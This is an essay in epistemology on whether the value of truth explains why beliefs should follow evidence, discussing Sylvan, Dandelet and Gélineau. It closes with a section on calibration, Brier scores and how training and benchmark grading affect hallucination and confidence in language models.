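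This answers the charge of circularity, since one of two equivalent properties can still explain the other. But the comparison with the painting works partly because we can see that a painting is beautiful without knowing about its atoms. To find the explanation informative, we need to understand respect for accuracy in a way that does not depend on already accepting the norm to follow the evidence.

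On Sylvan's general account, to respect any norm is to be disposed to do something only if one's reasons suggest that doing it is likely to meet the norm. This applies to honesty and equality as much as to belief. Combined with the truth norm, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true, the account implies that people should believe something only if their reasons suggest that it is likely to be true. It therefore explains the norm to follow the evidence as one instance of a general fact about respect, rather than just renaming it.

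However, the general account already gives evidence a privileged role. Suppose a father wants to divide his property equally among his children and consults tea leaves to find out what the house is worth. Even if he follows the leaves scrupulously, he doesn't take equality seriously enough, because tea leaves are not evidence of the house's value. So we have to know what counts as evidence, and assume that it should guide people, before we can say what strong respect for equality requires. If evidence should guide people in general, respect for accuracy can explain why evidence about the patient should govern beliefs about the patient, but it can't explain why evidence should guide people in the first place.

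It also matters whether the value of truth comes before the duty to respect it. An early draft of the theory, *The Foundations of Epistemic Kantianism* (Sylvan 2012), held that for truth to be an epistemic value is for it to be involved in standards that people ought epistemically to respect. On that version, the value of truth cannot explain the duty to respect it, because the value consists in there being such a duty. The later version puts the value first, so it offers an explanation of the duty, but it depends more heavily on the arguments that respect is the right response to that value.

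### Respecting evidential support instead

If evidential support is the fundamental epistemic value, as Bjelde argues, perhaps justified beliefs manifest respect for evidential support. Sylvan himself argues that people have a general duty to respect reasons, so it would not be strange to think that they should respect evidence as such.

The alternative of respecting evidential support rather than accuracy does well on all three arguments for respect. The demon's victim respects her evidence. A true belief that manifests respect for evidential support is better than one that does not, so the swamping problem does not arise. And someone could respect evidential support without trying to collect as many supported beliefs as possible. The arguments therefore support respect over promotion, but they do not show that accuracy is what people should respect. Sylvan notes that one could also build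 a version of his theory on knowledge instead of accuracy.

One reason to prefer accuracy nevertheless comes from the case of Anna and the weather service, in which she has excellent evidence for a statement that would become false if she believed it. Someone who respects accuracy has an obvious reason not to believe it. Sylvan's general account gives this result because its verdict depends on whether *believing* the statement would be likely to meet the truth norm. But someone who respects evidential support as such has no obvious reason to hold back. She could adopt a more complicated rule with an exception for such statements, but the natural reason for the exception is that the beliefs would be false.

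Accuracy also helps explain why knowledge is better than a justified false belief. The physician's evidence supports her belief equally well whether or not her patient is infected, and she may respect that evidence equally well too. If only evidential support mattered, it would be hard to say what her belief lacks when the patient is healthy. Bjelde would reply that the truth of a belief is not an epistemic matter, but many people will find it more plausible that a false belief has gone wrong epistemically.

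### Green and grue

Respecting either accuracy or evidential support requires drawing the right conclusions from evidence, and neither theory determines which conclusions are right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows why this matters. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Most people would conclude that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green, but someone who reasons the same way about "grue" will conclude that they will be grue, and therefore blue.

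She may care about accuracy as much as anyone. She can consider all the evidence, ignore what she would like to be true, and change her mind about emeralds if someone digs up a red one. Her opinions can also be coherent, so she can respect accuracy at least weakly. Most of us would say she does not respect it strongly, because the evidence supports the conclusion that later emeralds will be green. But we have to know already that the evidence supports this conclusion to apply the theory to her. The doctor who thinks the test works backwards presents the same difficulty, because respect for accuracy does not determine what a positive result supports.

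Sylvan deliberately leaves open what evidence is and how it indicates the truth, and he regards this flexibility as an advantage. His theory is meant to explain why certain factors justify beliefs, and other theories can identify those factors. This division of labour is reasonable, just as a theory of why people should keep their promises does not have to specify what anyone has promised. But the theory leaves part of the norm unexplained, because following the evidence involves favouring "green" over "grue", and we might have hoped that accuracy would explain that too.

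Sylvan could try to fill the gap by defining evidential support in terms of reliability, so that evidence supports a conclusion when reasoning of that kind usually leads to true conclusions. But nobody could use past success to show that reasoning with "green" is more reliable than reasoning with "grue", because both methods make the same predictions about every emerald examined before 2100. Facts about later emeralds could still make reasoning with "green" more reliable, whether or not anyone can show this yet. But if support depends on reliability, the demon's victim loses her justification, because her methods are unreliable in her own world. Sylvan says that he might accept, as part of an account of evidence, a requirement that methods be reliable in the actual world. This would protect her justification if her methods work here.

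The alternative is that evidence supports some conclusions over others whether or not such reasoning is reliable. The victim would then keep her justification wherever she was. Accuracy would explain why she should respond to what her evidence supports, but not why her evidence supports one conclusion rather than another.

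## Whether the value of truth can explain epistemic rationality at all

Sylvan hopes that the value of accuracy can explain why people should respond to their evidence, even if it cannot explain what their evidence supports. Dandelet (2024), in *Epistemic Rationality and the Value of Truth*, argues against any explanation of this kind, on which a belief is epistemically rational because it is a fitting response to the value of truth. She thinks that such explanations fail no matter which response is said to be fitting, and that we have to look beyond the value of truth to understand what epistemic rationality is and why it matters.

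Dandelet uses "veritism" for the view that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value and that rational belief is defined by its relationship to that value. She grants that this theory would be attractive if it worked, because it would be simple and would explain why an irrational belief fails to meet a standard that matters, not merely "some standard or other".

### Love of truth

Dandelet examines consequentialist, deontological and virtue-theoretic versions of veritism. Consequentialists think the fitting response to truth is to promote it, while deontologists such as Sylvan think it is to respect it. Virtue theorists think rational beliefs manifest good intellectual character, particularly a love of truth. In Linda Zagzebski's version, roughly, a belief is justified if someone with virtuous motives and a virtuous person's understanding of the situation might hold it in the same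 circumstances. For example, a physician who loved the truth would read her patient's test results attentively rather than consult her lucky number.

An example in Sosa's *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism* (2021) helps explain the appeal of this approach. Suppose Big Brother brainwashes people into believing everything in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, and all of it is true. This promotes truth very effectively, but it seems deplorable even from an epistemic point of view. Sosa concludes that it matters how a belief is related to the truth. On his own theory, believing is like shooting at a target, and the best beliefs succeed because of the believer's competence. Big Brother's victims have true beliefs, but not because of their own competence.

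Pritchard also appeals to the virtues. He defends the view that truth is the fundamental epistemic good against Catherine Elgin, whose epistemology is not centred on a concern for truth. On his conception, someone who desires the truth does not simply want as many true beliefs as possible, so she need not memorise a telephone book.

However, a theory that relies on the virtuous person's motives may make truth less special. Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, objects that a virtuous inquirer values justified belief and knowledge for their own sake, not only as means to truth. Also, if truth is valuable because virtuous people love it, virtue is more fundamental than truth. A veritist would do better to say that we can discover what is valuable by considering what virtuous people love. Sjölin Wirling (2024), in *No Virtuous Insulation*, draws a similar distinction between an "ontological"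 and a "methodological" way of putting virtue first, and suggests that only the methodological way is attractive.

### From a value to a response

Dandelet argues that the three versions of veritism face "eerily similar problems". According to Gélineau, Dandelet cannot find a way to derive epistemic norms from the value of truth, and concludes that veritists have to treat it as a brute fact that some responses are fitting and others unfitting.

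A consequentialist veritist has to explain why the scientist who could win a grant by believing in God should not believe in God. She could say that only the accuracy of that one belief counts, or only the direct results of a belief-forming process, but the value of truth does not seem to favour either restriction.

The deontologist can say that the scientist would disrespect the truth, but he has to explain why respect for truth takes the form it does. One juror might be so anxious to avoid error that she believes nothing she could be wrong about, while another so dislikes missing a truth that he believes anything even slightly more likely than not. Both could sincerely say that they respect the truth. Most people would think both go wrong, but this does not follow merely from the claim that truth merits respect.

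The virtue theorist has a similar problem. People make sacrifices for what they love, so a scientist who loved the truth might be especially keen to take the grant. A virtue theorist who replies that the right sort of love would stop her has to explain what makes it the right sort, and can't just say that it leads people to follow their evidence. Love of truth also seems unnecessary for rational belief. A bored clerk can rationally believe what he reads in a file even if he doesn't care what is in it. Zagzebski can count his belief as justified, since a virtuous person might share it, but the belief does not manifest any love of truth.

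### What a defender of respect could deny

A defender of respect might deny that an explanation fails if it ends with a brute fact. If someone asks why we should respect persons rather than create more of them, the answer may also be that respect is simply the fitting response to persons. Few people would conclude from this that the value of persons has nothing to do with how we should treat them.

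This is a reasonable defence of the general claim that truth merits respect. It would be less convincing if every detail of rational belief were a separate brute fact about what respect requires, because the value of truth would then explain very little. Sylvan reduces the number of such facts by treating respect for accuracy as one case of respecting a norm. But the juror who believes nothing satisfies Sylvan's requirement to believe only what one's reasons suggest is likely to be true, and the requirement does not specify how likely it must be.

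The defender could also question what is valuable. Sylvan, in *Truth Monism Without Teleology*, argues that people who take truth to be the only fundamental epistemic value should place that value in the standard of truth in belief, not in the state of believing truly. If a state is valuable, it is natural to ask why we should not produce more of it. We can meet a standard, fall short of it or ignore it, but we can't produce more of it. Choosing to respect the value of truth rather than promote it then looks less arbitrary.

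But this reply makes it less clear that the explanation begins with a value. Dandelet's veritist was supposed to use the value of truth to explain the standards for belief, so she cannot accept the definition in Sylvan's 2012 draft, which defines that value in terms of such standards. Sylvan's later theory, which puts the value first, depends on accuracy being valuable in some independent sense.

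### Valuable from whose point of view?

In a 2025 reply to Dandelet, Gélineau agrees that the veritists she discusses cannot derive norms from the value of truth, but he attributes this to their conception of value. They usually say that truth is valuable "from the epistemic point of view", just as winning is valuable from the point of view of chess whether or not it is worth anything outside the game.

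Gélineau imagines a Guild of Right Angle Appreciators whose members consider right angles fundamentally valuable. Some want to maximise the number of right angles, and others want to respect the ones that exist. The claim that right angles are valuable from the Guild's point of view cannot settle their dispute, because we have to look at the Guild's rules to find out what the claim means. If we thought the rules required maximising right angles and then found one that forbade it in certain circumstances, we would revise our description of what the Guild values rather than accuse it of misunderstanding the value of right angles. The rules therefore explain the value, not the reverse.

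The comparison is a fair challenge to at least one common definition of epistemic value. In *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, Perrine (2021) begins by equating epistemic value with value from the epistemic point of view, and takes that point of view to contain the standards for epistemic evaluation. A veritist who accepts this definition cannot easily use epistemic value to explain those standards, because the definition already relies on them.

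By contrast, Gélineau thinks that when something really matters, the way in which it is valuable determines how we should respond to it. The value of pleasure gives us some reason to prefer more of it to less. Friendship is valuable too, but not in a way that requires us to have as many friends as possible, and the value of politeness does not require anyone to stand at a door all day holding it open. He therefore asks whether truth matters in this way, and concludes that many truths do but some do not.

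He reaches this conclusion by considering several explanations of why truth matters:

- True beliefs are useful. But someone who is always late might benefit from believing that a thirty-minute journey takes forty-five minutes, and some discoveries about the foundations of physics are valuable although they have no use.
- True beliefs make our lives go better by connecting us with reality. Andrew Reisner defends this view, and it explains why a life in a perfect simulation seems worse than the same experiences in the real world. But nobody is better off for knowing the private thoughts that a close friend has written in her diary.
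- True beliefs satisfy our curiosity. But whether God exists would matter even if nobody were curious about it.
- Caring about a subject commits a person to caring about the truth about it, as Zagzebski argues. But there are many subjects that people don't care about and have no need to.

Veritists often respond to the objection that some truths are pointless by saying that significant truths are much more valuable. *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023) describes critics' complaint that veritists who say this have given up the claim that true belief as such is what has fundamental value.

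Sylvan can escape this dilemma if he is right that the standard of truth is what has value. It may not matter whether a man had toast or porridge for breakfast, but it would still be dishonest of him to lie about it. Similarly, even when a truth is not worth knowing, anyone who forms a belief about it should respect the truth. Gélineau's examples show that some true beliefs are not worth having, which Sylvan already accepts. But the comparison with honesty is imperfect, because a lie about breakfast deceives someone, while a careless private belief about blades of grass may affect nobody. Sylvan needs to explain why the standard matters even in such cases.

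### Truth as something communities need

To keep the idea that truth matters because it is useful, some philosophers have considered its usefulness to groups. Kelly had no use for the truth about how the film ended, but he belongs to a community that depends on its members to believe what the evidence supports.

Michelle Dyke applies this idea to groups such as juries and laboratories, and to society as a whole. A jury has to find out whether a defendant is guilty, and certain standards for weighing evidence help it do this. On her view, jurors have epistemic reasons to believe what those standards require. Michael Hannon and Elise Woodard give a similar explanation based on testimony. Nobody can investigate everything, so people have to rely on what others tell them. They keep testimony reliable by praising people who believe rationally and blaming or distrusting those who do not. Someone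 who knows that her neighbours follow the same rules as she does can accept their conclusions without repeating their work.

Gélineau objects that these theories allow people to sacrifice accuracy for the group's benefit. He imagines a community held together by beliefs about the cosmos that its members have no good evidence for. If they gave up these beliefs, many of the most reliable informants would leave, and testimony among the rest would become less reliable. The standards that best protect testimony would then require everyone to keep the unsupported beliefs. But the effect on testimony does not justify anyone's belief about the cosmos, just as the grant does not justify the scientist's belief in God.

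One reply is that a practice of trusting one another is useful only if people do not make exceptions whenever an exception would help. Gélineau answers that nobody in his example is making an exception, because the community's own standards require the cosmological beliefs. A defender could add that good standards have to be general, since people who exempt one subject from scrutiny will probably become careless about others. This is plausible for communities like ours, but if the members of Gélineau's community could exempt cosmology without becoming careless about other subjects, the defender would have to say that their cosmological beliefs were justified.

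Another of Gélineau's examples shows that what people believe may make no difference to the community. Mr Martin, a biology teacher, rejects evolution despite knowing the overwhelming evidence for it, but he never tells anyone. He teaches it as the curriculum requires, and his students learn the truth. If epistemic norms exist to keep testimony reliable, it is hard to see what is wrong with his belief, since his testimony is as reliable as that of a teacher who accepts evolution. A defender of this view might say that his habit of ignoring evidence could affect what he says about other things. Gélineau replies that we can imagine the habit disappearing before it did any harm, and Mr Martin would still have believed badly.

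A more basic problem is explaining why an isolated thinker's belief can be unjustified. Suppose Jan lives alone on a safe and fertile island and passes the time by tossing a coin. It lands heads ninety-nine times out of a hundred, and he concludes that it is fair. His belief is obviously unjustified, but he has no community whose needs could explain why. Dyke says that someone in this position still has practical reasons to form reliable beliefs, for instance about where she left her food, but nothing in Jan's life depends on the coin.

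The best reply is that a norm can exist because it is useful to a community and still apply to people outside it. A rule consequentialist might say that a rule against cruelty to animals is correct because it would have good results if people generally accepted it, and that a hermit who tortures a bird still breaks the rule. In the same way, we can judge Jan by the standards that our community needs. This explains why we would call his belief irrational, but it does not obviously explain why he should be bound by standards that serve our needs. Gélineau thinks that ninety-nine heads would be a reason to doubt that the coin is fair, whatever any community needed, and it is hard to disagree.

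### Two sources of epistemic norms

Gélineau proposes that epistemic norms have two sources. "Substantive" norms come from the value of truth and depend on how a particular truth matters to a particular person. "Basal" norms come from the good functioning of the mechanisms by which people form and revise beliefs, and apply whether or not the truth in question matters.

To illustrate substantive norms, he compares two readers of a school district report, which shows that children taught by a certain method have fallen slightly behind. Leah, who is on the school board, fails to take this in, and we can fairly blame her. Rachel, who is passing through town and picked up the report out of curiosity, misses this too but does nothing wrong. The truth about the teaching method matters to Leah because of her job, so she should have formed a belief about it.

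Gélineau thinks that the importance of a truth also affects how careful a person should be in forming a belief about it. Suppose Nora and Leo hear the same rumour that their colleague Sam is leaking confidential information. The evidence is good but not conclusive, and both believe the rumour immediately. Gélineau thinks Nora should have been more careful than Leo because she is a close friend of Sam's. Feldman and Conee would presumably reply that two people with the same evidence are equally justified, and that Nora has only been a bad friend. Gélineau doubts that much depends on whether we call Nora's failure epistemic, but it matters here because a failure of friendship would not help to explain the norm to follow the evidence.

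Gélineau's examples of basal norms are more mundane. Alice looks straight at a table and doesn't come to believe that one is there. Yanis insists that his brother is an impostor, even after the brother tells him things only his brother could know. These people would puzzle or worry us, but we would not blame them as we blame Leah. Gélineau takes this difference as evidence that the two kinds of failure violate different kinds of norm. Leah could have paid more attention, while something beyond their control has gone wrong in Alice and Yanis.

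Gélineau borrows an account of good functioning from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood in the past. Likewise, the function of belief-forming mechanisms is to produce true beliefs, or at least enough of them for people to get around. A mechanism that recorded every truth would overwhelm us. This explains why someone who has just watched a film should remember some of the plot but need not form a belief about every lamp in the background. Evidentialists find this difference hard to explain by evidence alone.

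Basal norms cover several cases that are problems for other theories. One such norm forbids forming beliefs arbitrarily, without evidence, so a person who decides on a whim that the number of ducks is even violates it, however pointless the truth about ducks is. Jan also violates a basal norm, although he has no community. The demon's victim may do well by these norms if she has an ordinary human mind, because a healthy mechanism can fail to achieve its purpose in a hostile environment.

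Gélineau also uses basal norms to block trade-offs. He holds that the value of truth never makes it right to believe something that basal norms forbid, so the scientist may not believe in God for the sake of her research. But he does not explain why basal norms always take priority. His evidence is that the two kinds of norm never seem to conflict, which he thinks would be surprising if they belonged to different domains. Someone who shares Dandelet's worry about brute facts could reasonably ask for an explanation, since Gélineau's theory would permit the trade without this priority.

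When the evidence is weak, Gélineau's theory may even permit people to go against it. He discusses Sara Aronowitz's suggestion that people may sometimes "explore by believing", because what they believe affects which possibilities they think to investigate. Suppose an investigator has just begun to look into a serious crime, and the evidence slightly favours the defendant's guilt. Gélineau says that temporarily believing in the defendant's innocence could be a fitting response to the importance of the truth, if it helped the investigator search for evidence that might clear the defendant. Gélineau does not commit himself to this view. Most evidentialists would say that the investigator should look for such evidence without believing anything yet.

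A bigger problem is that basal norms are too lenient to explain everything that evidence requires. Gélineau summarises them as "don't be weird", but some mistakes are common among healthy people. Suppose a man hears that a stranger is shy and tidy, and concludes that the stranger is a librarian rather than a farmer, forgetting that farmers are far more common. He isn't weird, and nothing depends on whether he is right. His belief therefore seems to violate neither a basal nor a substantive norm, but his evidence doesn't support it. Gélineau could raise the standard of good functioning above what is normal for human beings. He would then have to say what the higher standard is, and the obvious answer is that a mind works well when it believes what the evidence supports.

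### What is left for accuracy to explain

Accuracy has a smaller role in each of these theories than in Sylvan's. If epistemic norms serve communities, accuracy explains which standards a community should adopt, because testimony is useful only when it is mostly true. But accuracy is then a means to whatever the community needs, and a community with unusual needs could have reason to accept less accuracy.

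In Gélineau's theory, the value of truth explains why Leah should read her report carefully. But that value comes from her responsibilities to the children, and other truths get their value from friendship, curiosity or well-being. Accuracy is therefore not the foundation even of substantive norms. Basal norms depend on accuracy in a different way. Belief-forming mechanisms exist because they have produced true beliefs, even if many of those beliefs were worthless in themselves.

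Dandelet's criticism does not rule out explanations of this last kind, because they appeal to truth without appealing to its value. The same goes for the claim that belief has a built-in standard of truth, and for Gélineau's claim that a belief is justified if the person formed it in a way likely to produce a true belief. But anyone who stops appealing to the value of truth also gives up the veritist's answer to why rational belief matters. A heart that pumps badly matters because its owner needs the blood. If a man forms a belief about a stranger's job badly and needs nothing from it, the function of his mind can explain what has gone wrong without explaining why he should care.

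## Calibration and the training of language models

On Gélineau's account, certain mechanisms exist because they have produced true beliefs. Nobody designed those mechanisms, but engineers do design the process that shapes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They choose a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs score better. Some of these scores, such as the Brier penalty, measure accuracy, so we can see what happens when a model is rewarded for accuracy.

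Researchers often judge the result of training by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy and with responsiveness to evidence.

### Three forecasters

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration using the example of a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. A weak requirement is that her average forecast should match the overall frequency of rain. But if it rains on half of all days, she could meet this requirement by saying 0.9 on every dry day and 0.1 on every wet one. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed a stricter requirement, which is what people usually mean by calibration. It should rain on about 70% of the days when she says 0.7, and the same should hold for every other probability she uses.

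Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, of which 50 occur:

- A says 0.5 every time.
- B says 0.9 for 50 of the events, of which 45 occur, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 occur.
- C divides the events exactly as B does, but says 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

A and B are calibrated. C is not, because 10 per cent of the events she calls certain do not occur, and 10 per cent of those she rules out do. But C is more accurate than A. A's Brier penalty is 0.25 for every event. C's is 0 for 90 events and 1 for the other 10, for a mean of 0.10. B's is 0.01 for 90 events and 0.81 for the other 10, for a mean of 0.09, the lowest of the three.

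In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the mean Brier penalty into three parts, which explain why C beats A. We first put all the events with the same forecast into one group. Let $n_k$ be the number of events in group *k*, $f_k$ the forecast for them, and $o_k$ the fraction of them that occur. Let *N* be the total number of events and $\bar o$ the fraction of all events that occur. Then:

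$$\text{mean penalty}=\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals the penalty for stating the overall frequency every time, as A does. Resolution is higher the better a forecaster separates events that tend to occur from events that don't. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. (Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a larger value is worse.)

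| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

C's sorting of the events lowers her penalty by 0.16, and her exaggerated confidence raises it by only 0.01. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) generalizes this comparison, counting a forecast as useful if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. However, resolution is not enough without some calibration, because it does not depend on whether the events given higher probabilities happen more often. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs the opposite of the truth. The classifier separates the two kinds of event perfectly, so its resolution is as high as possible, but its miscalibration is 1.

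C's fault is also easy to correct. Anyone who knew her record could turn her forecasts into B's by reading her 1 as 0.9 and her 0 as 0.1. No such translation would improve A's forecasts, because A gives every event the same forecast.

We cannot tell from these figures whether any of the forecasters responds to her evidence. If the events are tosses of a fair coin, 0.5 is the forecast A's evidence supports. If she instead has a detailed report on each event and never opens it, she is ignoring her evidence but is just as well calibrated.

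A forecaster can even be calibrated while all her forecasts conflict with her evidence. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 claims, 50 about medicine and 50 about law, and that 45 of the medical claims and 25 of the legal claims are true. She is calibrated, since 70 of the 100 claims are true. But if she knows how often claims in each field are true, her evidence supports 0.9 for each medical claim and 0.5 for each legal one. So calibration does not guarantee that a person conforms to her evidence, let alone that she complies with it.

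### What next-word prediction rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. This penalty is strictly proper, so the model does best, on average, when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

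Training penalizes a language model for inaccurate predictions of text, not of the facts that the text is about. Suppose that 30 per cent of sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated about these sentences, although the capital is Canberra.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this problem would remain even if the training text contained no errors. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "She was born on" for someone whose birthday it has never encountered. Sentences like this usually continue with a date, so the model does best to spread its probability over all the dates, about 1/365 each. These probabilities correctly reflect its lack of information. But when the model generates text, it has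 to pick one date, and the reader sees a definite claim that is almost certainly false. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this happens. A model's probabilities can serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, if we count a statement as valid when its probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose we apply this test to a collection that is half training text and half random errors. The model's error rate when it generates text is then related to its error rate on the test:

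$$\text{generation errors}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{test errors}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, which is small for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference in how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and in the model's output. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could still reduce its penalty by scaling all of those probabilities up or down together.

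For facts that follow no pattern, the bound implies that the error rate is at least roughly the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

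A model could therefore avoid these errors only by being miscalibrated about text. Kalai and colleagues describe such a model, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It would be very bad at predicting what people write, but it would never state a wrong birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

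On multiple-choice questions, being calibrated about text is nearly the same as being calibrated about facts. If the correct letter follows each question in the text, predicting the next word means predicting the right answer. This may help explain a result in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D closely matched how often those answers were correct. Afterwards they matched much less well, which led many people to suspect that the later stages of training harm calibration.

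### Why guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When a question has a known answer, developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They also compare finished models on standard tests, called benchmarks, most of which are scored the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit.

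Under this kind of grading, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero. A model therefore does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, even if the question is about a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank would score nothing.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering is

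$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If we want answering to pay only when confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, we set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. The last penalty matches the earlier nine-to-one ratio between the badness of a false belief and the goodness of a true one. A test designer can justify such a ratio more easily than a veritist can, because how bad an error is depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and withhold uncertain answers when a mistake would be dangerous.

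If wrong answers aren't penalized, the more cautious of two models can score lower. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a safeguard on four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the instructions set the threshold at 0.5, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

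The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. This is a clear sign of overconfidence. It also shows that the remedy is limited, because a penalty makes abstaining the better choice when an answer is likely to be wrong, but the model still has to identify those cases.

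### Adding the Brier penalty to the reward

A more direct approach is to have the model state its confidence and to include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer was correct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier penalty for *q*.

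One might worry that the two parts would conflict. A model could give an absurd answer, such as "a teapot" for the capital of Australia, and state a confidence of 0. It would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right].$$

Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the best choice of *q* is *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual chance of being correct. An answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.25, compared with zero for the absurd answer.

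The proof requires a penalty with an upper limit, so not every strictly proper score would work. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Under it, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the absurd answer would be better.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Answering one of these questions normally requires combining information from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The right level of confidence therefore varied with the evidence the model was given.

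One way to measure calibration is to sort answers into ten bands of stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. By this measure, forecaster C has an error of 0.10, and A and B have none.

| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Brier penalty | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
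| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before reinforcement learning, while the new reward cut the error roughly in half. The average gap on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 points.

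Murphy's decomposition helps to show what the model learned. With the ordinary reward, the model had an accuracy of 63 per cent and a Brier penalty of 0.37, the penalty it would have had if it had always claimed certainty. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always stated 62.1 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with a penalty of about 0.235. With the new reward, the model's penalty was 0.21, only slightly lower. So most of the improvement came from no longer claiming certainty, and a smaller part from telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

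The model could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones to some extent. If we pick one of each at random, the correct answer has the higher stated confidence about 69 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. With the ordinary reward, the figure was 50 per cent, no better than chance.

The experiment does not establish why the model's confidence varied. Perhaps it fell because the model detected that a necessary paragraph was missing. But the reward depends only on the answer, the stated confidence and the truth, so the model would have received the same reward by relying on some incidental feature of the questions that happened to correlate with correct answers. Researchers have continued to build on the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, keeps the same reward and adds a measure of the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

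### How well calibrated models are

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on one street corner in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier penalties, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected penalty for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence.

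ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe these scores as measures of calibration, but the Brier penalty also depends on how often a model is right. A model that got 95 per cent of the questions right and always claimed certainty would have a penalty of only 0.05, about half the best score in the study, without ever expressing a doubt. The winner's own results illustrate the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so part of its success came from good answers and from sorting right ones from wrong ones.

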